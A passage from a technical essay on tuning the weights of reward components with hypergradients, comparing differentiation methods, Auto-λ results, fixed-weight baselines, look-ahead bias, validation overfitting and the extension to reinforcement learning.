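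A rule based on the raw inner product lacks this protection. *Sample-Level Weighting for Multi-Task Learning with Auxiliary Tasks* (Grégoire, Chaudhary and Verboven, 2023) computes the inner product of training and validation gradients for each example and task, sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The paper calls the inner product a cosine similarity, but its formula doesn't divide by the lengths of the gradients. For the two components here, the rule gives correctness a weight of 0.91, which rises to 0.99 when the reward is ten times larger. The rule did work well on a toy problem with 40% noise, where its test error was 0.03, compared with 0.86 for static weights.

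There is also some evidence from vision tasks that balanced gradients go with good results. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, trained a network with 19 different sets of fixed weights and found that the best sets made the tasks' gradients similar in length. For two gradients, their measure of similarity is

$$\frac{2\,|g_1|\,|g_2|}{|g_1|^2+|g_2|^2},$$

which equals 1 when the lengths match. At equal weights it is 0.8 for the original correctness and brevity gradients and 0.1 after the tenfold change. But Yang and colleagues scored all tasks as equally important. A company that cares much more about correctness than brevity may not want the two to pull equally hard.

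### Following a weight through several steps

A weight acts at every training step, not just one. At each step it adds its own push, and it also changes where the step starts from, because earlier pushes have already moved the parameters. A policy with one parameter $\theta$ shows how these effects combine. Let its weighted sum be $w\theta-\theta^2$, so that the first component rewards a large $\theta$ and the second penalizes it. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds $0.1(w-2\theta)$ to the parameter. If $z_t$ is the derivative of the parameter with respect to $w$ after $t$ steps, then

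$$z_t=0.8\,z_{t-1}+0.1.$$

Starting from zero, the derivative is 0.1 after one step, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three, and it approaches 0.5. For a policy with many parameters the rule is

$$z_t=(I+\eta H)\,z_{t-1}+\eta\,g_k,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records how the gradient of the weighted sum changes as the parameters move, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The hypergradient after $T$ steps is the inner product of $z_T$ with the validation gradient. In the example, the one-step value is only a fifth of the full effect, and in worse cases a short look-ahead can move a weight the wrong way.

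There are three main ways to compute the effect over many steps, and they differ mostly in cost.

#### Backpropagating through stored steps

The developer can use reverse-mode differentiation. This method runs the training steps, stores the policy after each one, and then works backward from the validation gradient at the final parameters. The inner product of this gradient with each objective's training gradient at the last step, times the step size, gives the effect of that objective's weight through that step. Multiplying the validation gradient by $I+\eta H$ gives the gradient with respect to the parameters one step earlier, and the algorithm repeats both calculations for that step. In the one-parameter example, with a validation gradient of 1, the last three steps contribute 0.1, 0.08 and 0.064, which add up to the same 0.244.

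One backward pass computes the gradient for all the weights, so the computing time is a small multiple of that for ordinary training, however many weights there are. But the method needs a lot of memory. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. For a policy with a billion parameters, the parameters and averages take about 12 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and storing them for 1,000 steps would take 12 terabytes.

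Maclaurin and colleagues avoided most of this storage by running gradient descent with momentum in reverse, recomputing each earlier state from the later one and storing a few extra bits to correct for rounding. But many training algorithms can't run backward. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, instead save a few checkpoints and rerun the training between them when they need a missing state. If the method splits the run into $k$ segments, each segment into $k$ again, and so on, it stores about $k\log_k T$ states and takes as much computation as $1+\log_k T$ training runs. For 1,024 steps and $k=32$, that is roughly 64 stored states and three runs. The reruns must match the original exactly, so the developer has to fix the order of the data and every other source of randomness.

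This method, called REPLAY, gives exact gradients for models with billions of parameters trained for thousands of steps. *GUILD* (2026) applies it to robot policies to find how each training demonstration affects the robot's final performance.

However, an exact gradient is not always useful. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often gave gradients that were infinite or did not help improve the result. The final score can change so erratically with the settings that its slope at one point is a poor guide to the score nearby. They had to redesign the training routine to make the score change more smoothly. Gradient steps then found a learning-rate schedule for an image classifier as good as one found by trying many values.

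#### Carrying the derivatives forward

The developer can also compute $z_t$ during training, using the rule above, and discard each old value. This method, called forward-mode differentiation, needs one extra list of derivatives for each weight, the same length as the list of numbers stored for training itself. For three weights and the billion-parameter policy, the extra lists take about 36 gigabytes. This memory does not grow with the length of training, which is why *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (2020) uses forward mode.

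The running time grows with the number of weights, because each list needs its own multiplication by the Hessian at every step. This doesn't require building the Hessian. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) explains that standard software can compute the product of a Hessian and a vector directly, in time proportional to the number of parameters. *A Stochastic Approach to Bi-Level Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta Learning* (2024) calls forward mode infeasible because its running time is proportional to the number of settings times the size of the model. That objection is fair for thousands of settings, but with three objective weights the extra work is only a few times that of ordinary training.

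Forward mode therefore seems to suit objective weights unusually well, particularly if the company wants to adjust them during the run. *Less is More* reduces the computation further by using one approximate Hessian for all the steps between consecutive changes to the objective weights.

#### Using the end point alone

The remaining approach ignores the path that training took. At the best parameters for given weights, the gradient of the weighted sum is zero. If $w_k$ changes slightly, the parameters must move so that the gradient is zero again, which requires

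$$g_k+H\,\frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial w_k}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_k}=-\,v^{\top}H^{-1}g_k.$$

This applies the implicit function theorem. In the one-parameter example, $g_k$ is 1 and $H$ is −2, so the derivative of the parameter is 0.5, the value that the step-by-step calculation approached.

The formula needs no stored steps, but it does need the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and inverting it exactly is out of the question. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, approximate the inverse with a Neumann series, a sum in which each term requires one more multiplication by the Hessian:

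$$-H^{-1}\approx\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{i-1}(I+\alpha H)^j.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the example gives 0.1 for one term, 0.18 for two and 0.244 for three, the same values as before. Lorraine and colleagues proved that, near the best parameters, using $i$ terms of the series is equivalent to differentiating through $i$ training steps, and replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix is equivalent to looking one step ahead. So the one-step hypergradient is also a crude approximation of the implicit one.

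"Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation" used this method to tune millions of settings with only a few times the memory and compute of standard training. The method applies the approximate inverse to the validation gradient only once, so adding more weights takes little extra compute. But the series converges only if $\alpha$ is small enough. In the example, an $\alpha$ of 1.1 would make each term 1.2 times the size of the previous one, with the opposite sign, so the series would diverge. The formula also assumes that training has finished, so it is less accurate if the company changes the weights while the policy is still improving quickly.

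The table compares the costs for $P$ parameters, $K$ weights and $T$ training steps.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra compute | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | A few lists of $P$ numbers | A validation gradient and $K$ inner products | Misses later effects |
| Reverse, every step stored | Grows with $T\times P$ | A small multiple of training, for any $K$ | Memory |
| Reverse, with REPLAY | Grows with $P\times k\log_k T$ | About $\log_k T$ more training runs, plus the backward pass | Reruns must match exactly |
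| Forward | Grows with $K\times P$ | Grows with $K\times T$ | Slow for many weights |
| Implicit, with $i$ terms | Grows with $P+K$ | $i$ Hessian products for each hypergradient | Training must be close to finished |

### Auto-λ, step by step

Auto-λ, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is a clear example of the one-step method in use. It comes from supervised learning, where a network tries to make its losses on several tasks small, so the signs are the reverse of those for rewards. With $\lambda_k$ as the weight on task $k$, each round makes three updates:

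$$\begin{aligned}
\theta'&=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\sum_k\lambda_k L_k^{\text{train}}(\theta)\\
\lambda&\leftarrow\lambda-\beta\,\nabla_\lambda\sum_k L_k^{\text{val}}(\theta')\\
\theta&\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\sum_k\lambda_k L_k^{\text{train}}(\theta)
\end{aligned}$$

The algorithm takes a trial step with the current weights, adjusts the weights to reduce the validation loss after that step, then returns to the original parameters and takes the real step with the new weights. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates. This update adds to each weight separately, unlike the multiplicative update, and the weights need not sum to 1.

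Computed directly, the middle update requires differentiating through the trial step, which is slow. Liu and colleagues replace this with a finite difference. They take the validation gradient $v$ after the trial step, move the original parameters a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along it in each direction, and measure every task's training loss at both points. For task $k$ the derivative is then approximately

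$$-\alpha\,\frac{L_k(\theta+\epsilon v)-L_k(\theta-\epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

The fraction estimates the inner product $g_k\cdot v$ without a separate gradient for each task. With the numbers from the first example and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, correctness would differ by 0.04 between the two points, and dividing by 0.02 gives the inner product of 2. This shortcut made training about 2.3 times faster, and its weights differed from the directly calculated ones by less than 0.05 on average. Auto-λ still took about three times as long as training with equal weights.

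The "validation" batches in these experiments came from the training set. In each round, Liu and colleagues used one batch to update the network and a different one to update the weights, and they report that a separate validation set led to similar weights. Using the same batch for both reduced the average gain over single-task networks from 9.66% to 8.17% in one test. Drawing both batches from the training set saves data, but the network eventually trains on every batch, so the weights can't correct for overfitting to the training set as a whole. It also wouldn't help a company whose validation set contains something the training set lacks, such as human ratings of clarity.

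Liu and colleagues tested Auto-λ on NYUv2, a set of indoor images, and CityScapes, a set of street scenes, with three tasks on each. They used a standard network in which the tasks share most layers, and another with an attention mechanism for each task. The table shows the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task. Uncertainty weighting, the method of Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, gives a task more weight when its loss is small.

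| Dataset and network | Equal weights | Uncertainty weighting | Auto-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2, standard | +3.57% | +6.50% | +8.21% |
| NYUv2, attention | +4.27% | +7.69% | +9.54% |
| CityScapes, standard | −0.92% | +0.86% | +2.56% |
| CityScapes, attention | +0.43% | +1.16% | +3.75% |

Auto-λ had the best average every time, although uncertainty weighting did better on one of the CityScapes tasks with both networks. Each figure is the mean of only two runs.

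In a further test, Liu and colleagues added a useless task, predicting random noise, and started every weight at 0.1. The weights on the three real tasks rose above 1, while the weight on noise reached only 0.12. They present this as evidence that Auto-λ can avoid harmful tasks, but their other runs suggest that it only leaves the weight on a useless task near its starting value. When every weight started at 1, the weight on noise ended at 1.00 and the average gain fell from 9.66% to 1.42%. When every weight started at 0.01, it ended at 0.02. The one-step formula probably explains this. The gradient from random noise has no consistent relation to the validation gradient, so the derivative for its weight averages about zero and the weight barely moves. If the weights had to add up to 1, the weight on noise would have fallen as the weights on the useful tasks rose.

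### Comparisons with well-chosen fixed weights

Equal weights are a weak standard, since a developer who can do a few training runs would try other values. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) examined whether trying a range of fixed weights is enough to trace the Pareto front of a neural network. Gama and Grassi (2025) report in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* that it was, with different fixed weights tracing a curve of trade-offs and each specialized method reaching just one of the possible solutions. Poor tuning of the simpler baselines could explain the gains reported earlier for specialized methods.

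Yang and colleagues tried 20 sets of fixed weights and compared the best with ten automatic methods, not including Auto-λ. On CityScapes, the best fixed weights beat single-task networks by 1.42% on average and the best automatic method beat them by 0.92%, while equal weights did 10.62% worse than single-task networks. On NYUv2, the best fixed weights gained 6.73% and the best automatic method gained 6.35%. Reporting the best of 20 results slightly overstates how well the search performs, and its lead over the best automatic method is small. But good fixed weights do much better than equal weights, so a method that beats equal weights may only have found better fixed weights.

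Gama and Grassi did include Auto-λ, and they tuned every method's learning rate. They tested the methods on a task with overlapping handwritten digits, a harder version of CityScapes, and QM9, where a network predicts 11 properties of molecules. The figures are again average changes relative to single-task networks.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Auto-λ | Fixed weights | Best automatic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
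| Digits | −9.0% | −4.2% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Cityscapes | −5.3% | −4.6% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| QM9 | −135.7% | −186.9% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Auto-λ did worse than the fixed weights on all three datasets, and on QM9 it also did worse than equal weights. On Cityscapes, Gama and Grassi tried seven learning rates for Auto-λ's weights, and the lowest, one ten-thousandth of the network's rate, worked best. At that rate the weights probably hardly changed, which would explain why the result was so close to that of equal weights.

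Finding the fixed weights in this comparison required an earlier training run, however. Gama and Grassi ran another automatic method, averaged the weights it produced, with more emphasis on the later ones, and trained again with the averages held constant. The result therefore shows that weights may not need to change during training, but not that good weights are easy to guess. On QM9, one set of these fixed weights also gave unstable results, ranging from about −50% to −95% across runs. In all three cases the automatic weights had settled near constant values late in training, which may be why fixed weights did nearly as well.

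The main argument for hypergradients over a search is thus that they take less compute. One training run on NuScenes, the largest dataset that Yang and colleagues used, takes 156 hours, so 20 trials take 3,120 hours. If Auto-λ's threefold overhead held there, a run would take 468 hours, although the developer would need more runs to choose a learning rate for the weights. Yang and colleagues' own method is even faster. It uses the first fifth of a single run to find weights that balance the tasks' gradients, then keeps them fixed. On NuScenes, its best version gained 0.37% over single-task networks, while the searched weights gained 0.44%. However, it uses no validation data, so it can't identify which tasks are useful.

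A search can also take less compute than expected. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the best fixed weights were fairly consistent across networks of different depths and widths. In one pairing of image datasets, the best weight was always between 0.2 and 0.4. A developer with three reward components could therefore search on a small model and reuse the weights on a large one. A hypergradient is probably worth using only if it works better than this.

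## Choosing the look-ahead and the size of the validation set

Learned weights can be wrong even when the validation score measures exactly what the company wants. If the look-ahead is too short, the hypergradient leaves out a weight's later effects, which may outweigh the early ones. If the validation set is too small for the number of weights, the weights fit chance patterns in that sample. The company can reduce either error, but a longer look-ahead sometimes makes the overfitting worse.

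### How one-step updates go wrong

*Less is More* contains a very simple example of a look-ahead that is too short. A model has a single parameter $\theta$ and two training losses,

$$L_0=\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2\quad\text{and}\quad L_1=\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2,$$

which are lowest at 0 and at 1. The validation loss is the same as $L_0$. With a weight of $w$ on $L_0$ and $1-w$ on $L_1$, training eventually settles at $\theta=1-w$, so the right weight on $L_0$ is 1.

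Suppose the parameter starts at −10, the step size is 0.1 and both weights are 0.5. The training gradients are −10 for $L_0$ and −11 for $L_1$. One step moves the parameter to −8.95, where the validation gradient is also −8.95. The one-step formula then gives the derivative of the validation loss with respect to each weight:

$$-0.1\times(-10)\times(-8.95)=-8.95\ \text{ for }L_0,\qquad -0.1\times(-11)\times(-8.95)\approx-9.85\ \text{ for }L_1.$$

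These are losses, so the negative derivatives mean that more weight on either $L_0$ or $L_1$ would help. $L_1$ appears to help more, so it gains weight at the expense of $L_0$. This happens because the parameter is far to the left of both targets and has to move right in any case, and $L_1$ moves it farther per step because its target is farther away. $L_1$ does harm only after the parameter has passed 0, which is far beyond the reach of a single step.

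With the multiplicative update and a rate of 0.5, the weight on $L_0$ falls to 0.39 after one update, 0.06 after ten, and about 0.03 after 23, just before the parameter passes 0. The derivatives then increase the weight on $L_0$, but it takes more than 100 updates in total to return to 0.5. *Less is More* proves that, for a fixed number of one-step updates, the final weight is below 0.5 if the parameter starts far enough away, and approaches 0 as the starting distance grows. The error therefore does lasting damage if training ends before the weights recover.

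A longer look-ahead avoids the problem. After $T$ steps, the derivative for $L_1$ minus the derivative for $L_0$ is

$$\theta_T\,(1-0.9^{T}),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the parameter at that point. This favors $L_0$ only if $\theta_T$ is positive, which takes 29 steps from −10. With a look-ahead of 50 steps, the first update raises the weight on $L_0$ to 0.56, and every later update raises it further. The required look-ahead grows slowly with distance. Starting from −1,000 would take 73 steps.

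Something similar could happen with the coding assistant. Early in training, it might pass more tests by learning to finish its programs before the length limit cuts them off. A one-step hypergradient would then raise the weight on brevity, even if much shorter answers would later make its programs less correct.

### How the best look-ahead grows with the training budget

Looking further ahead has a price. In the algorithm that *Less is More* analyzes, the weights change only at the end of each look-ahead, so a budget of $N$ training steps allows $N/T$ weight updates. The paper bounds how far the learned weights fall short of the best ones, measured in validation loss:

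$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}+\Big(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{2}\Big)^{T-1}(c_2\,\eta\,T+c_3)+c_4\,\delta.$$

The term with the square root grows with the look-ahead because there are fewer updates. The middle term is the bias from stopping early, which eventually shrinks almost exponentially. This bias depends on the step size $\eta$ and on $\mu$, the least curvature of the training losses. The last term comes from using an approximate Hessian with error $\delta$, and more training does not remove it.

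Balancing the terms that depend on $T$ gives a best look-ahead proportional to $\log N$ when the gradients are exact. When the gradients come from random batches of data, the best look-ahead is proportional to $\sqrt{N\log N}$, because noise keeps the parameters from settling and the bias shrinks more slowly. If the budget rises from a thousand steps to a million, the best look-ahead doubles with exact gradients and grows about 45-fold with noisy ones. Because the constants are unknown, a developer can't use the theory to decide whether to start with 10 steps or 100.

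The proof also assumes that every training loss is strongly convex and that the validation loss is a convex function of the weights. Neither assumption holds in general for a neural network. In the noisy case, the result requires the training step size to shrink as the look-ahead grows.

The experiments in *Less is More* are small, but their results agree with the theory. The paper trains an image classifier on handwritten digits from three sources: ordinary images, strongly rotated images and images with some wrong labels. The validation images were rotated, so the rotated source should have received the most weight. With budgets of both 1,000 and 5,000 steps, short look-aheads gave that source too little weight and led to a high validation loss. Intermediate look-aheads worked best, and very long ones did worse because the step budget then allowed too few updates to the weights.

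These experiments also looked further ahead with little computation by replacing the Hessian with a small constant times the identity matrix. The derivative for each weight is then the step size times the inner product of the validation gradient and a decaying sum of that source's training gradients, with the sign reversed for losses. The decay is slow, so older gradients still count. This method avoids the Hessian products of ordinary forward mode, so the computation would be manageable for three reward components.

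### Short-horizon bias in learning rates

The worry about short look-aheads comes from research on learning rates. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) coined the term short-horizon bias for the tendency of short look-aheads to favor quick gains over long-run performance. In a simulation of training on a noisy quadratic loss with 1,000 parameters, choosing the best learning rate and momentum for the next step, at every step, gave a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. The best fixed settings gave 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the whole run gave 4.25.

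This happened because steep and shallow directions of the loss favor different learning rates. Noise moves the parameters most along steep directions, and lowering the learning rate reduces that movement at once. But progress along shallow directions requires a high learning rate for a long time. The effect was also large in a real network trained on handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was over a thousand times higher with a learning-rate schedule tuned using a 100-step look-ahead than with one tuned for all 20,000 steps.

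For learning rates, Wu and colleagues found that the bias disappears if the gradients have no noise or if the loss curves equally in every direction. They therefore hoped that larger batches, by reducing noise, might make short look-aheads safe. Objective weights are different because they change the solution that training converges to, while a learning rate mostly affects how quickly it converges. One-step updates to the objective weights fail even in the quadratic example, which has no noise and only one direction.

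The learning-rate version of the bias can also affect objective weights. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, halving all of them has the same effect in plain gradient descent as halving the learning rate. Tuning them with a short look-ahead could then shrink every weight, because doing so quickly reduces noise. Fixing the sum of the weights prevents this.

Longer look-aheads have not always helped. In *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021) tuned the learning rate, momentum and penalty on large parameters while small networks trained. With exact derivatives, they normally looked back over 5 steps. On standard regression datasets, looking back over the entire run of 4,000 steps did not improve the results. On a dataset of clothing images, a longer window gave no gain for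 the same amount of computation. The full-run version on the regression data updated the settings only 30 times, compared with 400 for the 5-step version, so having fewer updates may have canceled the benefit of the longer window.

Clarke and colleagues also tried giving every parameter its own learning rate. In theory, this should reduce short-horizon bias because steep and shallow directions no longer have to share a rate. It worked much better on some datasets and worse on others. They suggest that the many extra settings may have overfitted the validation data.

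### Fitting the validation set too well

Lorraine and colleagues tested how severe this kind of overfitting could get. They trained an image classifier on 50 images and used another 50 for validation. From the validation images, they learned a separate penalty strength for each of the classifier's more than 50 million parameters, or about a million penalties per validation image. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the validation set but much lower accuracy on new images. The penalties contain no labels, but they determine which parameters can grow, and with so many of them the algorithm could find a combination that happened to classify all 50 validation images correctly.

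*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization* (Cherian, Taube and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with other classifiers. All reached at least 98% accuracy on the 50 validation images and did far worse on new ones. Even a linear classifier of handwritten digits overfitted, although it has only about 7,850 parameters and as many penalties.

Overfitting of this kind can happen without a neural network or gradients. Cherian and colleagues also generated 500 examples in which 500 random inputs had no relation to the label, and used half of the examples for validation. They then added inputs to a linear model one at a time, using the validation error to choose each one. As they added more of these useless inputs, the validation error fell while the error on new data rose.

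*Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains when learned settings overfit by looking at how much the algorithm's result depends on any single validation example. An algorithm is $\beta$-stable if replacing one validation example with another and rerunning the whole algorithm changes the expected loss on any example by at most $\beta$. The paper proves that the average gap between the validation loss and the loss on new data is then at most $\beta$.

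For weights learned by stochastic gradient steps, the gap grows roughly no faster than

$$\frac{U^{\kappa}}{m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(1+\eta\gamma)^{2T}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of validation examples, $U$ is the number of weight updates, and $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The constant $\gamma$ limits how sharply the training gradient can change. The left expression describes the effect of more updates, and the right one the effect of a longer look-ahead. Doubling the validation set halves both. If $\eta\gamma$ is 0.01, extending the look-ahead from 10 steps to 100 makes the right expression six times larger.

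The exponential growth is a worst case for general losses, so it need not conflict with the advice to look further ahead. When the training losses are strongly convex, the bound does not grow with the look-ahead. *Less is More* derives its best look-ahead in this setting, so the theory supports longer look-aheads where they add no risk of overfitting. For neural networks, a developer has to weigh the two errors by experiment.

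Bao and colleagues found such a trade-off in their experiments. In one, they learned about 200,000 settings from 100 validation images. With a look-ahead of 256 steps and many updates, the validation loss kept falling while the loss on new images rose. With a look-ahead of one step, the settings didn't even fit the validation images well. They saw a similar pattern when they used 200 validation images to learn a weight for each of 2,000 training images, half of which had wrong labels.

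The stability bound has limits as a guide. It assumes that the learning rate for the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates so far, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge is not usual practice. The number of weights also affects the bound only through constants that describe how sharply the loss responds to the weights, so we can't tell from the bound alone how much safer it is to learn three weights than three million.

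### What regularization does

Bao and colleagues proved that penalizing large values of either the learned settings or the model's parameters can make the algorithm more stable. In most of their experiments, either penalty reduced overfitting. Using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone, and a very strong penalty sometimes made training unstable.

The penalty should pull the objective weights toward a sensible starting balance. Pulling the weights themselves toward zero would bring back the collapse that occurs when learned weights appear in their own score. If a softmax produces the weights, inputs of zero give equal weights, so an ordinary penalty on the inputs pulls toward equal weights. A penalty on the inputs' distance from other starting values pulls toward the balance those values give.

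Cherian and colleagues used a different penalty, which grows when the training and validation gradients differ during training. Averaged over six combinations of classifier and dataset, it raised accuracy on new images by 12% compared with the simpler safeguard of choosing the classifier with the smallest parameters among those that did best on the validation set. They set the strength of the penalty using data outside the training and validation sets, which probably inflated the result, although a wide range of strengths gave similar results. They derived the penalty from a bound on the error on new data, but concede that the bound is currently too loose to guarantee anything.

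### With three weights, the main limit is noise

Three objective weights that add up to 1 leave only two numbers free, far too few to memorize 200 programming problems. Cherian and colleagues say that tuning a single penalty does not overfit the validation data, for the same reason. In an experiment by Lorraine and colleagues, setting aside the usual 10% or so of the data for validation worked well for one penalty, but one penalty per parameter needed a much larger share.

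The company still has to deal with sampling error. If the assistant's true pass rate is 80%, the standard error of its score on 200 problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}\approx0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The measured pass rate would usually fall between about 74% and 86%. Getting the standard error down to one point would take 1,600 problems.

Comparing two policies on the same problems is more precise, because only the problems on which they differ add noise. Suppose new weights fix 6% of the problems and break 4%, a true gain of 2 points. With 200 problems, the standard error of this gain is about 2.2 points, so the company could easily measure a loss. It would need about 1,000 problems for the gain to be twice its standard error.

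The hypergradient has the same weakness. Suppose that the derivative for correctness exceeds the derivative for brevity by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across validation problems. The measured average difference would have the wrong sign about one time in four with 200 problems, and about one time in 400 with 3,200 problems.

More weight updates do not remove this error if they all use the same 200 problems. Errors from randomness in the training batches or in the assistant's sampled answers differ from one update to the next, so they tend to average out. But if the 200 problems happen to reward brevity more than programming problems in general do, every update pushes the weights toward brevity.

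A search over fixed weights faces sampling error too. If the company tried 25 sets of weights that were in fact equally good, and their errors were independent, the best would look about 5.6 points better than it really was. Because every policy faces the same problems, the errors overlap and the illusion would be smaller. Bao and colleagues proved that for a search over $S$ settings, with scores between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most

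$$\sqrt{\frac{\log S}{2m}}.$$

With 200 problems, this gives 9 points for 25 settings and 15 points for 10,000. The gap grows very slowly with the number of settings tried, and in their experiments search did not visibly overfit. Search was a poor way to choose 200,000 numbers, since the validation loss hardly fell even after 10,000 trials. But with fewer settings to learn, it reached a validation loss similar to the gradient method's and did better on new data. This is another reason for the company to compare its learned weights with those found by a small search.

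### Why weighting networks are hard to train

A network that chooses weights for each prompt or training example has many more parameters to learn, which increases the risk of overfitting. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, found that such a network can fail before it overfits, because the hypergradient is too noisy to train it properly. Their network gives each training image a weight, and they trained it with a one-step hypergradient from a validation set. The ratio of the average gradient's strength to its variation between batches was roughly ten times lower for this network than for the image classifier it was meant to help.

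They attribute the noise to competition between the weights, which add up to 1 in each batch. An example gains weight only if its gradient agrees with the validation gradient more than the current weighted average does. As the examples that agree most gain weight, that average rises and fewer of the others exceed it. Du and colleagues proved that if each example's agreement stayed constant and one example had the highest, it would end up with all the weight, much as correctness took nearly all the weight from brevity in the earlier case with constant gradients.

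In real training, the concentration was less extreme but still large. A single image in a batch of 64 or 256 could have between 5% and 25% of the total weight. If one image in a batch of 64 has 25% of the weight and the rest is split equally among the others, the batch is only about as informative as 14 equally weighted images. The hypergradient then depends heavily on which image has the most weight.

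Larger batches reduced the problem. The table shows the average accuracy of Du and colleagues' method on four image benchmarks, and the effect of changing the information given to the weighting network.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 68.26% |
| Full method, batch of 64 | 70.96% |
| Full method, batch of 256 | 72.68% |
| Full method, batch of 1,024 | 73.75% |
| Batch of 1,024, raw image as the only input | 68.20% |
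| Batch of 1,024, training loss as the only input | 69.85% |

The full method gives the weighting network designed inputs, such as how closely an image resembles the validation images and how often the classifier forgets it during training. When the network received only the raw image, it did no better than no selection, even with large batches. A less noisy gradient does not help if the inputs contain little information about which examples are useful.

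The size of the validation set also mattered. When Du and colleagues reduced it to five images per class on three of the benchmarks, their method's average accuracy fell from 65.40% to 61.48%, which was still above the 57.76% without selection. An earlier weighting network, which used only the training loss as input, scored 57.01% with the small validation set, slightly worse than no selection.

These results concern weights on images rather than on reward components. A gating network trained through a hypergradient would probably have similar trouble, since it also has to learn how to weight each input from a weak signal. Learning three global weights avoids much of this trouble, because every example in the batch contributes to the estimate for each weight.

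### Practical rules

When there are only a few global weights, the company can test the look-ahead before relying on it. Starting from a saved copy of the policy, it can compute the derivatives after 1, 10, 50 and 200 steps and see whether the order of the components changes. With forward mode, this takes fairly little extra compute, because each point of comparison needs only one more validation gradient. The company should then use the shortest look-ahead that gives the same order as the longest, and repeat the test later in training. The test can miss a reversal that occurs beyond its longest look-ahead. In the quadratic example, a test that stopped at 20 steps would have shown a stable but wrong order.

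The validation set should be large enough to detect the smallest improvement that matters. If the company cares about a gain of 2 points in the pass rate, 200 problems are too few and 1,000 are about the minimum. The company can estimate the noise in the derivatives by recomputing them on random resamples of the validation problems, and leave the weights alone unless the difference between the components' derivatives is at least twice its standard error. If it can't collect enough problems, it should keep the weights close to their starting values.

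For a network with thousands or millions of weights, the company needs a much larger share of its data for validation. Lorraine and colleagues found that retraining the model on all the data, with the learned settings held fixed, then becomes important. Large batches and informative inputs should come before a longer look-ahead, because a more accurate formula helps little if its result is mostly noise. The company should also keep some data out of both the training and validation sets. It should stop adjusting the network when the network's score on this held-out data stops improving, and keep the network only if it beats three global weights on the same data.

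## Applying the method to reinforcement learning agents

A hypergradient combines the training gradient of each reward component with the gradient of the validation score. In supervised learning, software computes both gradients directly from a loss. But a reward such as "the program passed its tests" or "the pole fell" comes from running a program or simulation, and software can't differentiate it. Reinforcement learning estimates both gradients from samples of the policy's behavior, so the method still works, but with much more noise.

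### A gradient through sampled actions

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. It has one parameter $\theta$ and chooses A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The parameter starts at 0, so both actions are initially equally likely. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. A misleading shaping reward with weight $z$ gives 0 for A and 1 for B, so in training A earns 1 and B earns $z$.

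REINFORCE multiplies each action's reward by the derivative of the action's log-probability, which is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. On average, one step of size 0.1 therefore moves the parameter to

$$\theta'=0.1\times(0.5\times0.5\times1-0.5\times0.5\times z)=0.025\,(1-z).$$

Raising the weight $z$ lowers the parameter $\theta$ at a rate of 0.025. If $z$ is 1, $\theta$ stays at 0, where the average true reward rises by 0.25 per unit of $\theta$. The derivative of the true reward with respect to the weight is then −0.025 × 0.25, or −0.00625, so the weight should fall. In this calculation, the rewards only multiply the derivatives of log-probabilities, so the method doesn't require differentiating the rewards.

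In practice, the algorithm estimates both factors from samples. Suppose it uses four actions for the training step and four more to measure the true reward afterward. If the first four are all A, the shaping reward never appears, so the estimated derivative is zero. If the other four are all B, every true reward is zero, so the estimated derivative is zero again. About one estimate in eight is zero for one of these reasons, and most of the rest are too large or too small.

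### Why each update needs fresh samples

An image classifier's validation set stays the same throughout training. For an agent, only the starting points, such as the prompts or a robot's initial position, can stay the same. The behavior being scored has to come from the current policy. If the company scored 200 saved answers, it would get the same score whatever the weights were, so the derivative of the score with respect to the weights would be zero. The company therefore has to sample new answers to its validation prompts every time it updates the weights.

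Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *PARL*, identify this as the main difference between bilevel reinforcement learning and ordinary bilevel problems. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and let $U(\tau)$ be its score. The gradient of the average score with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[U(\tau)\sum_h\nabla_w\log\pi_{\theta^{*}(w)}(a_h\mid s_h)\Big],$$

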